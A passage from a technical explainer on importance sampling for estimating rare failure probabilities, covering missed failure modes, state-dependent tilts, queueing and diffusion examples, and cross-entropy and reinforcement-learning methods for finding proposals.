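At smaller n, where the event is only moderately rare, the one-mode estimates are erratic. The estimate is too low at n = 20 and too high at n = 30, with relative standard deviations of 27 and 115. Balsubramani attributes this to occasional samples from another mode with enormous weights. A binomial calculation supports this explanation. At n = 30, about three samples in 40,000 should have one of the other letters in the majority, while at n = 40 there is about a one-in-seven chance of seeing any. Once the event is rare enough that these samples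 seldom appear, the estimates become steady but wrong.

The identity in the paper's title helps explain why a single tilt cannot represent such an event:

−log(probability of the event) = n D(ω‖P) + C.

Here P is the true distribution of a single draw, and ω is its distribution in samples where the event occurs. The relative entropy D(ω‖P) measures how far ω is from P. C measures the dependence among the draws that comes from conditioning on the event. In the four-letter example, each letter is equally likely to be the frequent one, so ω equals P and D(ω‖P) is zero. Samples where the event occurs therefore have the same overall letter frequencies as ordinary samples, and differ only in how much the draws within a sample agree.

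The reservoir has a similar symmetry. Floods have an average shock of about 1.06 and droughts of about −1.06, so the average over all failures is zero. An analyst who averaged all the failed trajectories to find the tilt direction would conclude that no shift was needed, so the failures have to be separated into modes first.

### Can some modes be left out?

Bai and colleagues argue that requiring a proposal to cover every dominating point is often too strict. If the reservoir's drought threshold moves from −16 to −32, droughts make up only about two parts in 10¹¹ of the failure probability. With the upward shift alone, 10,000 runs estimate that probability with a relative error of about 2%, and leaving out droughts makes no practical difference. Yet the relative second moment is still about 3 × 10¹¹, because a drought would have an enormous weight if one appeared. Judged by its variance,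 this proposal would need more than 10¹³ runs.

Their alternative criterion, *probabilistic efficiency*, concerns how close the estimate is likely to be to the true value. It puts the same limit on growth in the number of runs as asymptotic efficiency does. Within that limit, an estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if, at any chosen level of confidence, its relative error goes to zero, and weakly efficient if the error stays below 100%. The weak standard therefore allows an estimate of half the true value but not an estimate of zero.

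The main theorem splits the failures into a part the proposal handles well and a remainder. Let p₂ be the true probability of the remainder, q₂ the chance that a run from the proposal lands in it, and v the squared relative error of one run for the first part. With n runs and an accepted risk ε, where nq₂ is less than ε, the relative error is at most

√(v/(n(ε − nq₂))) + p₂/p,

except with probability ε. In this formula p is the probability of the whole event. The first term covers sampling error and the chance of landing in the remainder, and the second is the share of failures left out. For the reservoir with the distant drought threshold, v is 4.5, and 10,000 runs at ε = 0.05 give a bound of 9.5%. When droughts begin at −16, the second term is a half, and no feasible number of runs reduces it.

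Bai and colleagues prove that, under standard light-tailed assumptions with finitely many dominating points, tilting only to the most probable point is strongly efficient. If several points are equally probable to leading order, the proposal must include them all.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In Glasserman and Wang's example with a threshold of 1.5, the lower side contributes 0.8% of the probability with 10 shocks and 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of it with 100. Ten million runs from the upward tilt never reach the lower side. With 10,000 runs, the one-sided estimator, whose variance goes to infinity, performs about as well as the efficient one.

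In another test, a ten-step random walk fails if it ever reaches an upper barrier, which gives ten dominating points. At the rarest level reported for this comparison, the estimated failure probability with one tilt is 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% margin of 0.52 × 10⁻⁸. Using all ten tilts gives a similar estimate, 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, but widens the margin to 1.12 × 10⁻⁸.

In this walk, between 15% and 26% of the true failure probability lay outside the first point's region. The single tilt still worked because most of those failures were close to that region, and between 0.4% and 1.4% of its runs reached them. Bai and colleagues found that the failures whose weights would cause trouble made up at most about two parts in 10⁸ of the total. A mode therefore needs its own tilt only if it contributes appreciably to p and the existing proposal rarely reaches it.

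The reported intervals were less reliable than the estimates. For the walk, the nominal 95% intervals from the single tilt contained the true value about 93% of the time when the event was least rare. As the event became rarer, coverage fell to about 89%, then recovered to about 95%. Coverage for the full mixture was also below 95% in several cases, and was 86% in one.

Leaving out a mode causes a large underestimate when the walk can also fail by reaching a second barrier below the starting point, and the two barriers are equally likely to be reached. Across six levels of rarity, the single upward tilt gives between 47% and 52% of the mixture's estimate. At the rarest level it gives 9.43 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 0.63 × 10⁻⁸, while a much longer run of the mixture gives 1.90 × 10⁻⁷. Bai and colleagues classify this estimator as weakly efficient and say that it gets the magnitude right, but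 its interval excludes a true risk twice as high, which may be unacceptable for a safety decision.

### When the analyst does not know which modes are negligible

The theorem requires the remainder to be both unlikely to appear in the simulation and a small part of the true probability. The analyst can't check this condition from the sample, because seeing none of the remainder is evidence only that it is unlikely to appear in the simulation.

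The two reservoirs have drought thresholds of −16 and −32. In 10,000 runs shifted by +1, both produce the same floods and, almost certainly, no droughts. Their estimates and standard errors are therefore identical, but the estimate is accurate for the −32 reservoir and only half the true value for the −16 reservoir. No diagnostic based only on these runs can distinguish the two cases.

Bai and colleagues could check their examples because they had information from other sources. For the random walk, they knew the remaining dominating points and sampled around each one. In another example, they estimated how often random noise on the 784 pixels of an image makes a neural network misread a handwritten digit. They checked those estimates against crude Monte Carlo at noise levels where failures were common enough, using as many as 10¹⁰ runs for the most accurate comparison. An analyst who could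 run enough crude Monte Carlo simulations of the system of interest would not need importance sampling.

A search that finds dominating points from most to least probable helps somewhat, because it limits how probable any remaining point can be. With independent standard normal inputs, the failures beyond a dominating point at distance r from the origin have probability at most Φ(−r). If the nearest point is at distance 4, missing one point at distance 5 adds less than 1% to the reservoir's original p, but 100 such points in different directions could together add as much as 90%. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, where the number of points stays fixed as the event becomes rarer, but in a real system p is fixed, so the analyst has to count the points.

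For the digit classifier, Bai and colleagues could search for the dominating points in order because the network's boundaries are piecewise linear. Finding the first 100 points still took a week, and many more may have remained. The points after the first ten accounted for 8% of the failure probability at one noise level and under 4% at a lower one. For a simulator whose equations the analyst can't inspect, a search isn't guaranteed to find the points in order. Bai and colleagues recommend the variance-based criteria as safer wherever finding every dominating point is feasible, and offer their own as a complement for problems where it isn't.

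If the analyst suspects a mode but isn't sure it matters, including it requires few extra runs. Suppose the reservoir's proposal gives the upward shift a 90% share and the downward shift 10%. If droughts turn out to be impossible, the estimate needs about 510 runs instead of 450. If droughts are as likely as floods, it needs about 1,400, compared with 10¹⁷ for the upward shift alone.

To guard against modes nobody has thought of, the analyst can simulate a share v of the runs from the true process, as Wang and Rhee do for heavy tails. With v = 10% and the rest shifted upward, the relative second moment for floods and droughts falls from 10¹⁵ to about 79,000. However, a drought appears in only about 3% of studies with 10,000 runs, so most studies still report about half the true probability. The reserved runs limit how much a missed mode can inflate the variance, but finding the mode requires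 a separate search.

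## Why nonlinear dynamics make the direction depend on the state

The mixture for floods and droughts picks one of two constant tilts at the start of a run and keeps it to the end. Many systems need a tilt that changes with the state, because a push that leads towards failure from one state can be useless or counterproductive in another. The zero-variance distribution gives the exact push for every state.

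### The ideal proposal one step at a time

Take a system that moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x) under its fixed policy. The hitting probability h(x) is 1 in every catastrophic state and 0 in every state where the run has ended safely. From any other state, the catastrophe can happen only by way of some next state, so

h(x) = Σ p(x′|x) h(x′), summed over all next states x′.

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected total reward from each state. The hitting probability is the value function for a reward of 1 on reaching the catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If the system has a deadline, the state has to include the time left.

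By Bayes' rule, the next state under the zero-variance distribution has probability

q(x′|x) = p(x′|x) h(x′)/h(x),

and the recursion for h makes these probabilities sum to 1. A single step has weight h(x)/h(x′), and over a whole run the intermediate values cancel to leave p.

Since h in the starting state is already the answer, in practice the analyst replaces h with an approximation g and draws x′ with probability proportional to p(x′|x)g(x′). A failed run then has weight

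w = (g(x₀)/g(x_T)) × the product over its steps of [Σ p(x′|xₜ) g(x′)]/g(xₜ),

where x₀ is the first state and x_T the last. Multiplying g by a constant changes nothing, so the analyst needs the shape of h but not its level. Each factor in brackets measures how nearly g satisfies the recursion. Small errors can build up: if every factor is 1% too large, the weight grows by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

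### Gambler's ruin

A counter starts at 1 and moves up by one with probability 0.3 or down by one with probability 0.7. The catastrophe is to reach 20 before 0. The recursion has the solution

h(x) = ((7/3)ˣ − 1)/((7/3)²⁰ − 1),

which gives p ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁸. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 1.7 billion runs for 10% accuracy.

The ideal probability of stepping up from state x is 0.3h(x+1)/h(x). It is 1.0 in state 1, 0.79 in state 2 and 0.73 in state 3, and it approaches 0.7 as x increases. In state 1 a downward step would end the run safely, so the ideal proposal gives it probability zero.

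Siegmund's tilt for this walk swaps the two probabilities, so the walk steps up with probability 0.7 in every state. Each successful run has 19 more upward than downward steps, so all successful runs have the same weight, (3/7)¹⁹ ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁷. About 4/7 of the runs succeed, so the relative variance per run is 7/4 − 1 = 0.75, and 75 runs are enough for 10% accuracy.

The swap corresponds to the approximation g(x) = (7/3)ˣ, which satisfies the recursion exactly and is wrong only at the lower boundary, where it equals 1 instead of 0. As a result, 3/7 of the proposal's runs end at zero and contribute nothing to the estimate, but the others all have equal weight. A constant tilt works this well because log h is almost linear in x, except near zero.

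### The ideal push for a diffusion

A diffusion is a continuous-time process with a drift b(x) and random noise of strength σ(x):

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW.

Over a short time dt, the change in X is normal with covariance σσᵀdt. For a small change, h(x′)/h(x) is approximately exp(∇log h(x) · (x′ − x)), which is an exponential tilt with θ = ∇log h(x). For normal noise this only shifts the mean, so the ideal proposal adds the drift

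σσᵀ∇log h.

The push is strongest where a small change in the state causes the largest relative change in the probability of catastrophe. If log h is nonlinear in the state, the push has to vary with the state.

### Two systems without a single best push

Suppose the operator of the 16-shock reservoir loses S², where S is the final level, and the catastrophe is a loss of at least 256, which means either a flood (S ≥ 16) or a drought (S ≤ −16). The shocks are uncorrelated with the loss, because a positive shock raises the loss when the other shocks sum to a positive number and lowers it when they sum to a negative one. A regression of loss on the shocks would therefore not show which way to push them.

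At level zero the ideal push is zero, because both sides are equally likely, but a direction emerges as the run proceeds. After a first shock of +1, floods account for 90% of the remaining failure probability, and after two such shocks, 99%. The fair-coin mixture behaves in nearly the same way. Given the current level x, it centres the next shock on +1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) and on −1 otherwise. The probability of an upward push is 50% at level 0, 88% at level 1 and 98% at level 2.

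In a double well, the size of the ideal push depends on the state. *Importance Sampling for Rare Event Tracking Within the Ensemble Kalman Filtering Framework* (Ben Rached, von Schwerin and colleagues, 2024) uses the potential V(x) = 1/(2 + 4x²) + x²/4. The drift −V′(x) pulls the state towards the bottom of a well at −0.71 or 0.71, and a ridge at 0 separates the two. If σ = 0.2 and failure means reaching 0.7 before −1, solving for h gives an ideal push of about 0.49 at x = −0.2, on the way up to the ridge. The push falls to 0.26 on the ridge and to less than 0.01 at x = 0.3, where the drift already carries the state towards failure.

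A constant push of 0.5 would be about right on the climb, but after the ridge it only makes the weights more variable. If the simulation keeps pushing after failure is certain, each further unit of time multiplies the second moment by exp(0.5²/0.2²) ≈ 520. This is the same penalty as for tilting inputs that don't affect the outcome.

Ben Rached and colleagues computed h numerically for stronger noise, σ = 0.5, and estimated the probability that a state starting near −1 exceeds a threshold within one unit of time. For a threshold of 1.2, the probability is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. Compared with crude Monte Carlo, tilting only the starting state halved the variance, the state-dependent push alone reduced it by a factor of about 3,000, and tilting both reduced it by a factor of about 125,000. If only the start is tilted, the best starting density is the true one times √h, because runs from the same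 start can still end differently. If the ideal push is also used, the best starting density is the true one times h.

### Fixed and feedback tilts as a game

Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains*, treat the choice of a tilt as a game between two players. One chooses the tilt to keep the second moment small, while an opponent, introduced only for the analysis, chooses the system's behaviour to make it large. The opponent is penalised for improbable behaviour but still gains from it if its weight is large enough. With a fixed tilt, the first player commits to one plan for the whole run, and the opponent can steer the system toward the outcomes with the largest weights, such as a drought under an upward tilt. A feedback tilt instead responds to the current state at every step.

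Dupuis and Wang prove that some feedback tilt is asymptotically efficient, under mild conditions on the failure set, for averages over a class of Markov chains that includes every irreducible chain with finitely many states. Their rule repeats the ordinary tilt's calculation at each step. It finds the most probable average over the remaining steps that would still produce a failure, then tilts so that this average becomes the mean. In the reservoir with floods only and eight steps left, a run at level 4 would get a shift of 12/8 = 1.5 per shock, while a run at level 12 would get 4/8 = 0.5.

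One test of the rule uses a chain with two values, +1 and −1. From +1 the chain stays or switches with equal probability, and from −1 it always returns to +1. The event is that the average over 60 steps is at most 1/6 or at least 1/2, which has probability 3.27%. In three studies of 10,000 runs, a fixed tilt towards the upper side gave estimates between 2.41% and 2.48%, with standard errors of 0.04 percentage points. A fourth study gave 16.71%, because one run from the lower side had a very large weight. The feedback tilt gave estimates between 3.17% and 3.35% in four studies.

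At 60 steps the event is not very rare, so the feedback tilt was hardly more precise than crude Monte Carlo. At 240 steps the probability is 6.35 × 10⁻⁶. Crude Monte Carlo produced no failures in 10,000 runs, while the feedback tilt estimated it as 6.29 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of about 1%.

The error from a fixed tilt can be much larger. In another test, Dupuis and Wang simulate two queues in series, each with room for six customers, and estimate the probability that either buffer is full for an unusually large share of the time. In one setting the true probability is 5.15 × 10⁻⁹. The fixed tilt gave 0.83 × 10⁻⁹, about a sixth of the true value, with a standard error of only 4% of the estimate. The feedback tilt gave 4.82 × 10⁻⁹.

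### Queues with an empty station

In these examples the fixed tilt failed because there were two routes to the catastrophe. It can also fail because of a boundary, even when a single route dominates. One example is a system of two stations in series with unlimited waiting room, where the catastrophe is the total number of customers reaching n before the system empties. Each step is an arrival with probability λ, a service at the first station with probability μ₁, or a service at the second with probability μ₂. A service step at an empty station changes nothing.

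The usual tilt swaps λ with the smaller service probability, here μ₂. Each arrival then multiplies the weight by λ/μ₂, and each departure from the second station multiplies it by μ₂/λ. As long as the second station has customers, the weight depends only on the total number of customers, much as in gambler's ruin. When that station is empty, each of its service steps still multiplies the weight by μ₂/λ but removes no customer.

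With λ = 0.1 and μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.45, such a step multiplies the weight by 4.5 and has a true probability of 0.45. A sequence of k such steps therefore contributes a term proportional to (0.45 × 4.5)ᵏ ≈ 2.03ᵏ to the second moment. This term grows without limit as k increases, so the variance is infinite.

According to Dupuis, Sezer and Wang's *Dynamic importance sampling for queueing networks* (2007), Glasserman and Kou proved in 1995 that the swap can fail when the two service rates are nearly equal and the arrival rate is small. *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks* (2023) takes an easy and a difficult case from their paper. The probabilities of arrival, first service and second service are (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) in the easy case and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) in the difficult one.

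Dupuis and colleagues fix the tilt by changing it near the boundary and keeping the swap elsewhere. In a band where the second queue is short, they use probabilities proportional to (μ₂², λμ₁, μ₂²), which are (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) for the rates above. Near the empty system, they use the true probabilities. In the band, the second station's service has its true probability again, so its empty service steps no longer change the weight. Customers now accumulate because the first station, rather than the second, is slow.

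The tilt blends smoothly between regions and takes hardly more computing time than the fixed swap. For n = 20, the true probability is 6.0 × 10⁻¹², and six studies of 20,000 runs gave estimates between 5.5 × 10⁻¹² and 6.3 × 10⁻¹². For n = 50, the estimate was 3.75 × 10⁻³¹, and the true value is 3.80 × 10⁻³¹. The results got worse when Dupuis and colleagues made the blending parameter, and with it the width of the band, too small.

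### Checking an approximation in advance

An analyst can sometimes prove that a tilt is good without running it. Blanchet and Lam describe a test that uses a non-negative function U with U ≥ 1 in every catastrophic state and, in every other state,

U(x) ≥ Σ p(x′|x) (p(x′|x)/q(x′|x)) U(x′).

The true second moment satisfies this relation with equality. Applying the inequality step by step shows that the second moment from x is at most U(x). For the swapped gambler's ruin, U(x) = (7/3)^(2(x−20)) passes the test and bounds the relative second moment by 3.1, while the actual value is 1.75.

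For large systems, the usual method takes logarithms and turns the condition into an inequality for the slope of a function. A function that satisfies the inequality everywhere is called a *subsolution*. For asymptotic efficiency, a subsolution only has to equal the exact solution at the starting state. In the tandem queue, the fixed swap corresponds to a function that violates the inequality exactly where the second station is empty.

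Blanchet and Lam use a subsolution to build a tilt for a point moving randomly in the plane. Each coordinate falls by 1 per step on average, with variance 1, and failure occurs if either coordinate ever reaches its high barrier. Reversing the drift of one coordinate makes it reach its barrier. Their tilt divides this change in drift between the two coordinates in proportion to exp(−2d), where d is the coordinate's distance from its barrier. If one coordinate is three units closer to its barrier than the other is, it gets 99.8% of the change. The resulting estimator has bounded relative error.

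### A perpetuity with infinite variance

A perpetuity is an endless stream of payments, each multiplied by a discount factor that depends on past interest rates. If rates can be negative, the factor can rise above 1 for a while, and the total value can become very large. *Efficient Rare-event Simulation for Perpetuities* (2012) gives an example in which the logarithm of the factor, X, is a Brownian motion with drift −μ and variance 1 per unit of time.

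The paper shows that Siegmund's tilt for high levels of X, here θ = 2μ, can give infinite variance at every threshold when used for the total, even though a large total usually comes from a high peak in X.

The simulation stops when the total passes the threshold, and the weight is exp(−2μX) at that moment. The total may come very close to the threshold while X is high and pass it only later, when X has fallen to −y and the payments are tiny. Under the true process, the probability of this falls as exp(−y), while the weight grows as exp(2μy). If 2μ is 1 or more, the second moment is infinite.

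The paper constructs a state-dependent tilt that gives an unbiased and asymptotically efficient estimator. A modified constant tilt can achieve bounded relative error, but in practice the analyst often has to truncate the infinite stream, which adds some bias.

### Rest points and deadlines

The ideal push can also depend on the time left. Dupuis, Spiliopoulos and Zhou (2015), in *Escaping from an attractor*, study the probability that noise drives a system out of a well in a potential V before a deadline T. Without noise, the system returns to rest at the bottom of the well. A standard tilt adds a push of 2V′(x), which reverses the drift from −V′(x) to +V′(x) and so follows the path out that is most probable when time is unlimited.

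The test simulates escape from the interval between −1 and 1, with drift −x and noise variance ε per unit of time, using ten million runs for each estimate. The relative error of a single run depends strongly on the deadline.

| Deadline T | Relative error of one run, for ε from 0.05 to 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 |
| 2.5 | about 1 |
| 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 14 | 42 to 51 |
| 18 | 139 to 378 |

With a short deadline, the push is too weak because the system has to leave faster than it would if time were unlimited. With a long deadline, some tilted runs stay for a long time near the rest point, where the push is almost zero, and their weights vary enormously. For this linear system, the second moment grows by a factor of about e per unit of time, which implies a roughly fivefold increase in relative error between T = 10 and T = 14, as in the table. Dupuis and colleagues warn that the measured errors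 are unreliable for large T.

At ε = 0.2 and T = 18, the probability of escape is about 20%, and the relative error per run is about 2 for crude Monte Carlo and 179 for the tilt. At ε = 0.05, the tilt is much better, with a relative error of 145 against about 2,800 for crude Monte Carlo. When T is large, the tilt improves at nearly the best possible rate as the noise goes to zero, so the usual efficiency theory would not reveal how large its error can be at a fixed noise level.

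The repair uses a more accurate push only near the rest point. There the system is approximately linear, and the best push has an explicit formula that depends on both state and time. The proposal returns to 2V′(x) farther out, and also shortly before the deadline because the push from the linear formula would otherwise become infinite. Dupuis and colleagues prove for one-dimensional systems that this combined tilt does not perform worse as T grows.

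The corresponding queueing problems don't have this difficulty because, without random fluctuations, a queue empties in finite time, whereas a diffusion approaches its rest point but never reaches it.

### When a constant tilt is enough

Because the ideal tilt follows the slope of log h, a constant tilt is adequate if log h is nearly linear along all the important routes to failure. Small departures from linearity at the edges do little harm if they only waste some runs, as in gambler's ruin, but they are serious if they let the weights grow, as happens when the second station is empty.

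Dupuis and Wang cite a proof that a fixed tilt is asymptotically efficient for one-dimensional averages under a condition that places all the failures on one side of the mean, as in the reservoir with floods only. *On state-independent importance sampling for the GI|GI|1 tandem queue* credits Sadowsky with a proof that a fixed tilt is also asymptotically efficient for a single queue with one or more servers, under mild conditions.

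An analyst can also vary the tilt with the state while keeping a single parameter. *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks* holds the parameter constant and uses a chosen function of the state to convert it into a different tilt at each step. The analyst then has only one number to tune, but still has to choose a suitable function.

Ben Rached and colleagues compute h directly for the double well, but this is practical only when the state has very few dimensions. For larger systems, they replace the state with the one coordinate that defines the threshold, solve for h as a function of that coordinate and time, and use the result to push the full system. This approximation ignores how h varies with the other coordinates, so it can miss a direction that matters before the threshold coordinate starts to move.

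## Finding the direction from pilot runs, optimisation and learning

For most simulators, the hitting probability is unknown and no formula gives the tilt. An analyst who can compute how the outcome responds to each disturbance can search directly for the most probable failure. With a black-box simulator, which only takes disturbances and returns outcomes, the analyst has to find the direction from pilot runs. But pilot runs under the true probabilities contain almost no failures.

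### Searching for the most probable failure

Suppose the disturbances in a run are independent standard normal variables, collected in a vector u. Their density is proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), so the most probable failure is the failing u closest to the origin. To find it, the analyst minimises |u| subject to the run's score reaching the failure threshold. For the reservoir, the solution is 16 shocks of 1, which lies at distance 4 from the origin and is also the standard tilt.

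If the analyst shifts the disturbances so that their mean is this point, u₁, the weight of a run is

w = exp(−u₁·u + |u₁|²/2).

For every failure with u₁·(u − u₁) ≥ 0, the weight is at most exp(−|u₁|²/2). These failures lie on the far side of the plane that passes through u₁ at right angles to the line from the origin. Failures on the near side have no such limit, so they need other points. A set of *dominating points* covers all the failures in this way, and the analyst can search for them one at a time:

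1. Find the failure u₁ closest to the origin.
2. Exclude all failures with u₁·(u − u₁) ≥ 0 and find the closest one that remains, u₂.
3. Exclude the failures beyond u₂ as well, and continue until none remain.

There can be many such points because a system can fail at different times. If the reservoir fails whenever its level reaches 16 during the 16 steps, each step has its own dominating point. The most probable failure at step k has k shocks of 16/k each and lies at distance 16/√k, which is 4 for the last step, 4.13 for the one before and 5.66 for step 8. A pendulum that can fall either way at any of 20 steps could have 40 such points.

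A curved failure boundary can have infinitely many most probable failure points. If failure occurs when u₁² + u₂² ≥ 16, where u₁ and u₂ now denote the two disturbances, every point on the boundary circle is equally probable. The failure probability is e⁻⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the half-plane beyond the tangent at any one point has probability Φ(−4) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than a tenth of the total.

The first-order reliability method also gives that smaller number. This standard engineering approximation replaces the failure boundary with a flat plane through the closest point. Renganathan and Booth (2026) note in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that the method loses accuracy when the boundary is strongly curved or there are several failure regions, and that it often needs gradients that a simulator may not provide.

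Optimisation doesn't need a failure to start from, because it can follow the score towards the threshold. But if it stops at a local optimum short of the threshold, the analyst has no tilt and has learned nothing about p. Even when it finds a failure, it can miss other failure modes. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search a black-box simulator for its most likely failure, and in a pendulum example that Corso and colleagues plot, it concentrates on a single failure mode.

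### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method requires a score that ranks the runs and a family of proposals with adjustable parameters θ, such as a shift for each shock. It needs no gradients. It seeks the θ that brings the proposal Q_θ closest to the zero-variance distribution Q₀, as measured by the relative entropy D(Q₀‖Q_θ). This is equivalent to maximising the average of log Q_θ(τ) over true failures.

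Since there are no true failures to average over at first, the method starts with an easier threshold and raises it. Corso and colleagues describe each round as follows:

1. Simulate N runs from the current proposal and compute their weights.
2. Sort the runs by score.
3. Set the threshold so that a fixed fraction of the runs, say 10%, reaches it, but never set it above the real failure threshold.
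4. Choose the θ that maximises the sum of w(τ) log Q_θ(τ) over the runs that reach the threshold.

For normal shocks with an adjustable mean, step 4 sets the new mean of each shock to its weighted average over the kept runs. The weights correct for these runs being drawn from the current proposal.

In the reservoir with floods only, three rounds are enough. The table gives the values that many repetitions would average to.

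| Round | Mean final level before | Threshold | Mean final level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 16 | 16.9 |

In the third round, the top 10% of runs would set the threshold at 18.4. This is above the real threshold of 16, so the method uses 16, which about a quarter of the runs reach. The final proposal shifts each shock by 1.06, close to the optimum of 1.03. With 1,000 runs per round and 450 for the estimate, the whole study takes about 3,450 runs instead of 3.2 million.

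The method works less well with many inputs because it fits each shift from a small sample. With 100 kept runs, each fitted shift has a random error of about 0.1. This does little harm with 16 shocks. But if the simulator also has 1,000 inputs that don't affect the outcome, the method will shift each of them by about 0.1 at random. As calculated earlier, such shifts multiply the second moment by about 22,000. To limit this error, the analyst can keep more runs per round or fit fewer parameters.

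### Two failure modes and one proposal

If the reservoir can fail in either flood or drought, the score is |S|. In the first round, the top 10% of runs have |S| ≥ 6.6, half with positive S and half with negative S. Their average shock is zero in expectation, so on average the method doesn't move the proposal. With 100 kept runs, the mean final level shifts by about 0.8 in a random direction, and the weights in the next round move it back towards zero. The threshold therefore stays near 6.6 and never reaches 16.

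With smaller rounds, chance determines which way the proposal tilts. If each round has 100 runs and keeps ten, the mean final level typically moves by about 2.65. If it moves up, only about 4% of the runs kept in the next round will be on the low side, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that all ten are on the high side. In that case the weights can't correct for the missing low runs, so the proposal keeps moving towards floods, and the final estimate is half the true probability.

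Letting the method adjust each shock's variance as well as its mean hardly helps, because the threshold then stalls at about 7.4. Letting the shocks be correlated works, and the fitted proposal then makes all shocks high together or low together. It needs about 1,750 runs for 10% accuracy. However, the method must fit 136 variances and covariances for 16 shocks, and that number grows with the square of the number of shocks.

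The alternative is to fit a mixture. Corso and colleagues assign each run to the component under which it is most probable, then update each component using only the runs assigned to it. With two components, each can specialise in one side. But the analyst has to choose the number of components, which requires an idea of how many failure modes there are.

### When runs only pass or fail

Some simulators output only whether the event occurred, not a score. The search then has no easier threshold to start from, so the first round must produce some real failures. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012) handle this case in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* by trying random parameters until a failure appears.

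Jégourel and colleagues use models made of rules with rates, and their proposal multiplies each rule's rate by one parameter. In a chemical example, molecules A and B combine into C, which decays into D and then E. The model has about 10¹⁵ states but only three rules, so the proposal has three parameters. The rare event is the number of D molecules becoming unusually large. To find a starting point, they drew random parameters and simulated 1,000 runs, repeating this until a run reached the target. This never took more than ten attempts. Twenty rounds of the cross-entropy method then reduced the variance by a factor of about 10⁷, judging by the sample variance. Random search would be much less likely to succeed with hundreds of parameters.

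If a rule happened not to fire in any of one round's failures, its parameter would be set to zero and it could never fire again. This would violate the support condition if some failures need that rule. Jégourel and colleagues halve the parameter instead, so the rule can still fire but becomes less likely to after each round in which it is absent from the failures.

In the chemical example, the first parameters seemed to give a very low variance, but later rounds showed that they did not. The number of runs that reach the target can also fall as the proposal improves, because the method is designed to match the true proportions of different failures rather than to produce as many failures as possible. A second example, a repair model with 40,320 states, is small enough for an exact calculation. The average estimate for this model, excluding the first two rounds, was 1.7% too low.

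### Learning the hitting probability

The ideal proposal depends on the state through the ratio h(x′)/h(x), and reinforcement learning has standard methods for learning functions like h. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, apply one of them. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, keeps an estimate v(x) of the hitting probability and updates it after every step:

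v(x) ← (1 − a) v(x) + a ρ (r + v(x′)).

Here a is a learning rate that shrinks over time, ρ is the weight of that single step, and r is 1 if the step reached the catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The method then multiplies the true probability of the disturbance that led to x′ by (r + v(x′))/v(x) to get its unnormalised probability under the proposal, with a small minimum so that no disturbance's probability falls to zero. Xu and colleagues state that, for a finite number of states and actions, v converges to h and the proposal converges to the zero-variance proposal.

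In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.4%, the method met their convergence criterion after an average of about 550 runs, compared with 19,300 for crude Monte Carlo. Larger problems need approximations. Xu and colleagues represent the proposal by a neural network and v by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between observed values.

Until some run fails, r is always zero and gives no information about the direction. For a rare event, Xu and colleagues therefore start from a proposal with a larger variance than the true distribution. This "warm start" works if wider variation alone produces some failures. They suggest using knowledge of the system to design the starting proposal.

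### Tests at a road intersection

Xu and colleagues' hardest test is a driving scenario in which one car turns left across an intersection at constant speed while a second car behaves randomly. Under the true distribution they crash in 1.7 runs per million, so crude Monte Carlo would need about 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a single crash. When training starts from the wider distribution, the resulting proposal produces a crash in 75% of runs. It makes the second car accelerate early in the run and then leaves its behaviour almost unchanged.

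Xu and colleagues say the estimate converges to the true value within about 1,000 runs, but their own table of results supports a weaker claim. Over five repetitions, the average estimate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 60% too high, and the standard deviation is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, larger than the probability itself. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 180,000 runs, roughly 180 times as many, to reach the same root-mean-square error, but a single study of this kind could still easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The reported estimate is the approximation of v at the starting state, so any error in that approximation is an error in the estimate. An analyst could avoid this by freezing the trained proposal and computing an ordinary weighted average from new runs.

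The cross-entropy baseline did worse, and its failure was more misleading because it produced crashes even more often than the learned proposal. Its estimate was still almost zero in all five repetitions. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the failure modes. Another baseline divided the continuous states and actions into a grid and learned v for each cell. Its average estimate was about 1,400 times too high.

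The learned method did no better than crude Monte Carlo on less rare events. In an easier version of the intersection, where 6.3% of runs end in a crash, the two methods had almost the same error. In a simulated moon landing with a failure probability of 0.13%, the learned method's error was about three times larger than crude Monte Carlo's.

### Learning from whole runs

Corso and colleagues extend the cross-entropy method to proposals that depend on the state. They raise the threshold gradually, as before, but a neural network computes the mean of each disturbance from the current state. They train the network with gradient steps instead of using the exact fit. They test this policy-gradient version, and another that learns a value function, on the pendulum. Each trial has 50,000 runs, including training runs. The table gives the average error over ten trials as a share of the true failure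 rate, 1.96 × 10⁻⁵.

| Method | 1 proposal | 2 proposals | 4 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, same push in every state | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Policy gradient | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Value function | 56% | 30% | 34% |

With one proposal, the policy-gradient estimate was on average 51% too low across ten trials, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The pendulum falls left and right about equally often, so this error is consistent with every trial missing one side. Repeating the study would not have revealed the problem, because all ten trials gave similar estimates. With two proposals, each specialised in one direction, and the estimate was on average 4% too low.

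The value-function version gained less from a second proposal because each proposal tended to spread across both sides. Corso and colleagues also tried using the true distribution as one of the proposals, but this didn't improve the results, probably because runs sampled from it almost never fail. In early experiments, neither version worked when each step had many disturbances.

### Keeping a population of likely failures

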